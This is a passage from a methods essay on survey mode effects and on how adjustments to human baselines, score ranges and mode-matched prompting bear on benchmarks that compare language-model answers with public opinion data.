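In *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey*, Kolenikov and Kennedy propose a version that keeps this information. It assumes each person has an underlying inclination to say yes, which answering by phone raises or lowers. Suppose people with a certain set of traits say yes 70% of the time by phone and would do so 50% of the time on the web. The method leaves every "no" unchanged and randomly selects about 29% (20 / 70) of their phone "yes" answers to change to "no", repeating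 the process many times.

They tested the methods on a 2012 survey from the Portraits of American Life Study, which asks a panel about religion, politics and daily life. Most people received a web questionnaire, followed by a phone call if they didn't respond. A random 13% received only a phone call at first. They compared 1,102 web respondents with 93 from the phone-only group. The table shows the share who said yes, before and after adjustment towards the web answers.

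| Question | Phone-only group | Web | Everyone, unadjusted | Logistic regression | Linear regression | Kolenikov and Kennedy's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave time to help close family in the past year | 92.6% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Gave time to help neighbours in the past year | 59.8% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.4% | 35.7% |
| Had a major financial crisis in the past five years | 14.2% | 34.9% | 32.9% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

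The overall figures move by only one to three points because most people had answered on the web. The methods give very different results for the 154 people who answered by phone after not responding on the web. In this group, 75% said they had helped close family. Linear regression lowers that to 58% and Kolenikov and Kennedy's method to 60%, but logistic regression raises it to 77%. A baseline made up entirely of interviews would depend just as much on the choice of method.

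Kolenikov and Kennedy prefer their own method because it leaves web answers unchanged and moved the estimates in the expected direction. But they had no outside record of who helped their neighbours, and that shift is an improvement only if the web answers were more accurate. The adjustment also made the phone group's figures much less precise. On helping family, the standard error rose from 2.7 to 9.1 points.

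Some differences between modes don't fit these methods. When asked whether they had experienced a miracle, phone respondents chose both "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often than web respondents, which a bias in one direction can't produce. When asked about abortion, 5% of phone respondents refused to answer, while no web respondents did.

The study tested 297 questions and found significant differences on 19. Only four remained after it excluded questions with too many missing answers and controlled for demographics, and none was about religion or morality. This is weak evidence that questions on those topics are free of distortion. With 93 people in one group, chance could hide a gap of about 11 points on an evenly split question, which is larger than Pew's gap on churchgoing.

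Jans and colleagues compared similar methods with ordinary weighting, using 1,433 phone interviews and 902 web or paper questionnaires from New York City. With each sample weighted to match the population, the phone results differed from the web and paper results by 1.5 to 2.3 points on three health questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Regression brought the estimates closest to the phone results, based on a combined measure of bias and random error. But that measure counts any difference from the phone survey as error, so a method scores well if it reproduces what people told the interviewers, whether or not it was true.

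#### When the answer affects the choice of mode

All these methods rely on recorded traits to separate mode effects from selection effects. *Evaluating mode effects in mixed-mode survey data using covariate adjustment models* (2014) warns that these traits must meet strong assumptions, which researchers generally ignore. It proposes controlling instead for traits that explain the measurement effect. For churchgoing, one such trait might be how much respondents care what a stranger thinks of them, but few surveys ask about that.

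Mode effects are hardest to correct when the opinion itself affects which mode people use, as it would if very religious people avoided web surveys. Tomova and colleagues show that controlling for common causes can't remove the resulting bias. Imputation doesn't avoid it either, because it predicts phone respondents' answers from those of people who chose the web.

#### Reweighting by mode

Reweighting changes how much each respondent counts but doesn't change their answers. Most surveys weight respondents the same way regardless of mode. *An Adaptive Mode Adjustment for Multimode Household Surveys* (2021), by J. Michael Brick and colleagues, instead proposes multiplying the weights for a mode by a factor that depends on how unbalanced the sample is. In two surveys that started on the web and followed up in another mode, this appeared to reduce bias and made the estimates only slightly less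 precise.

Pew Research Center already uses the method. According to its *2024 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology*, Pew adjusted the weights of people who answered offline before matching the sample to the population on age, education and other traits. Of the 5,626 respondents, 45% answered online, 49% on paper and 6% by phone.

Weighting adjusts for who responds. Suppose half a sample answers online and half by phone, and 50% of the online group and 40% of the phone group say they never attend religious services. The overall figure is 45%. Counting each phone respondent one and a half times lowers it to 44%. This improves the estimate if the sample had too few of the kind of people who answer by phone. But if the phone respondents exaggerated their attendance, the new weights give that exaggeration more influence. Mode-specific weights, which make each mode's sample match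 the population separately, don't correct misreporting either.

#### Desirability scales

A survey that includes a social desirability scale seems to allow a more direct correction. The researcher adds each person's score to the regression, then predicts what everyone would have said with a low score. If 70% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers say they help their neighbours, and the two groups are the same size, the correction lowers the overall figure from 60% to 50%.

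The survey data look the same whether the high scorers were flattering themselves, in which case 50% may be right, or really are more helpful, in which case the true figure is 60%. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* adds that corrections based on these scales don't transfer cleanly to language models, so a tester couldn't simply apply the same correction to both the human and model answers.

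### Borrowing an estimate from another survey

The regression and imputation methods can't estimate a mode effect for a country where everyone talked to an interviewer, because there are no answers from another mode to compare. The builder has to borrow an estimate from another population and subtract it. Tomova and colleagues point out an advantage of this approach, which is that the builder doesn't need to know why people chose one mode over another. The effect does have to be about the same in both populations.

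*Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement* (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,692 people in England, aged about 20 to 40, answered on the web, by video or in person. Web respondents tended to report worse health, lower life satisfaction and more financial difficulty. Few of the effects exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, and none reached 0.3. The researchers then used these estimates to simulate what two British cohort studies would have found if everyone had answered on the web.

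The relationships between variables changed by only 0.004 standard deviations on average. Benchmarks that test whether a model links the right opinions together may therefore be less vulnerable than those that compare the shares of people giving each answer. This is only modest reassurance, because in one of the cohorts 90% of women and 83% of men had already answered on the web, so the simulation had few answers to change.

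Builders can look up estimates in the Centre for Longitudinal Studies' free *mode effects database*, which is searchable by question, mode and country. It accompanies *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026), a systematic review of 90 experimental studies with 4,113 estimates. Mode effects in the review were typically below 0.2 standard deviations, but were larger for sensitive subjects and when only one of the modes used an interviewer.

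An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is substantial for a benchmark, although it is small by convention. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share saying yes. If answers are evenly split, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the effect equals ten percentage points. If 10% say yes, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the effect equals six points.

The review also found that mode effects depend on the question, the modes and the population, so a builder can't simply apply American estimates to Egypt or Indonesia. Silverwood and colleagues report that 41 of the 90 studies came from the United States. Apart from three international studies, none came from Latin America, South Asia or the Arab world, although the review covered only work in English. Reporting was often poor, and 32 studies didn't give proper sample sizes.

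### Reporting a range

When no adjustment is credible, the builder can score each model against every plausible baseline. Suppose 58% of people gave the socially approved answer to an interviewer, and similar experiments suggest that the interviewer raised that share by 0 to 10 percentage points. The share who would give that answer privately is then between 48% and 58%. Model A gives the approved answer 45% of the time, and model B gives it 60% of the time. The table shows their Wasserstein scores.

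| Baseline | Model A (0.45) | Model B (0.60) | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.88 | A |
| 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.925 | Neither |
| 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 | B |

The models' ranking flips when the human baseline crosses 0.525, halfway between the two models' rates. A builder who used only the interview figure would report that B wins by 0.11. To be honest about the uncertainty, the builder would have to report a tie, with scores of 0.87 to 0.97 for A and 0.88 to 0.98 for B. The builder can still say that B gives the approved answer 15 percentage points more often than A.

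One model can beat another at every possible baseline even when their score ranges overlap. A model at 0.65 would score between 0.83 and 0.93, which overlaps with B's range, but B scores 0.05 higher at every baseline. The builder therefore has to compare the models at each baseline before calling a tie. Finding a single model's range also requires checking the baselines in between, since a model at 0.53 scores 0.95 at the lowest and highest baselines but 1 in the middle.

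When scores are averaged over many questions, the builder can compare a model's lead with the largest change that baseline errors could cause. If 20 of 144 questions are sensitive two-option questions and their baselines could be off by up to ten percentage points, that change is 2 × 0.10 × 20 / 144, or about 0.028. Errors within these limits could not reverse a larger lead, but they might reverse Model B's lead of 0.004 in the earlier 144-question example.

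For questions with three or more options, the builder also has to specify which answers gain share and which lose it. On the immigration question, moving ten percentage points from "change for the better" to "change for the worse" changes an ordered score twice as much as moving them to the middle option.

The range depends heavily on the builder's judgement. Someone who wants a clear winner could choose a narrow range, so it is best to fix the range before testing any models and publish the evidence for it. If nobody knows which answer people in a country feel pressure to give, the range should extend in both directions, from 0.48 to 0.68 in this example. The range covers only the mode effect. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and it is larger when each interviewer questions many people.

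### Telling the model which survey it is in

Builders could also change the prompt instead of the human data. In mode-matched prompting, the tester tells the model that it is answering a phone interviewer or filling in a form alone, depending on how people took the survey. A forecasting prompt could ask the model what share of people would give a certain answer to a phone interviewer.

Naming the survey mode is worthwhile when asking a model for a forecast because it makes an ambiguous question precise. Whether it also makes the forecast more accurate is unknown, since there seems to be no published direct test of whether models reproduce human mode effects. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* varied the wording of its prompts but not the survey mode. GPT-4's answers became more flattering when it received many personality questions at once, which shows that models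 can respond to the setting, but not that they would respond to a phone call as people do.

Pew's 2014 experiment could provide a demanding test of whether a model reproduces mode effects. A model that does should show a gap in churchgoing between survey modes mainly among men, and no gap in religious identity. Its answers about discrimination against Black people should shift in opposite directions for white and Black personas. A model that merely gives more polite answers whenever the prompt mentions an interviewer would fail.

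The tester would also have to separate the effect of the setting from ordinary prompt noise. If that noise were as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's on homosexuality, about 14% of the scale, detecting a five-point effect would take about 63 independent wordings for each setting. Using the same wordings in both settings and changing only the sentence about the mode should reduce that number, because much of the noise would cancel out.

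A model could also pass by reproducing Pew's published results from its training data, so the test should include experiments published after its training. Passing in the United States wouldn't show that a model can estimate web answers for a country where only interviews exist. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found, using the European Social Survey, that simulated respondents mainly reflect assumptions about their country. A simple average of neighbouring countries recovered national levels better than the simulation did. Mode-matched prompting, like the calibration method that Li and colleagues propose, might bring a model closer to its baseline without showing whether the baseline is wrong.

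### The cost of new bridge studies

New human data would be more useful than any of these adjustments, but collecting it is expensive. To measure a mode effect on an evenly split question to within five points, researchers need about 770 people in each mode, or about 2,100 to measure it to within three points. These figures are for simple random samples, and real surveys would need more. Surveying 770 people online in each of the 56 places where the World Values Survey relied on face-to-face interviews would take about 43,000 new respondents, and many of those places have no good way to reach a representative sample online.

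Adjusting for mode effects also adds analysis costs. Kolenikov and Kennedy point out that statisticians have to test and model each question separately, which delays publication. They found only one American federal or academic survey whose official figures included such an adjustment, a survey of hospital patients.

Researchers can save money by repeating only the sensitive questions in a few countries chosen to differ in religion and political freedom. They can also ask some of the same people again in the other mode, which removes most of the selection problem, although people may remember their first answers or try to be consistent. Where few people have internet access, an interviewer could hand the respondent a tablet and step out of earshot.

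Experiments outside the West don't always compare interviews with self-administered surveys, the comparison that matters most here. *Improving Inferences Based on Survey Data Collected Using Mixed-mode Designs* (2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, develops adjustment methods using an experiment in the Arab Barometer, a survey of public opinion in the Arab world. The experiment randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or a phone interview. It can help researchers combine data from those two modes, but a benchmark builder would still need a self-administered group to estimate what people in those countries would say without an interviewer.
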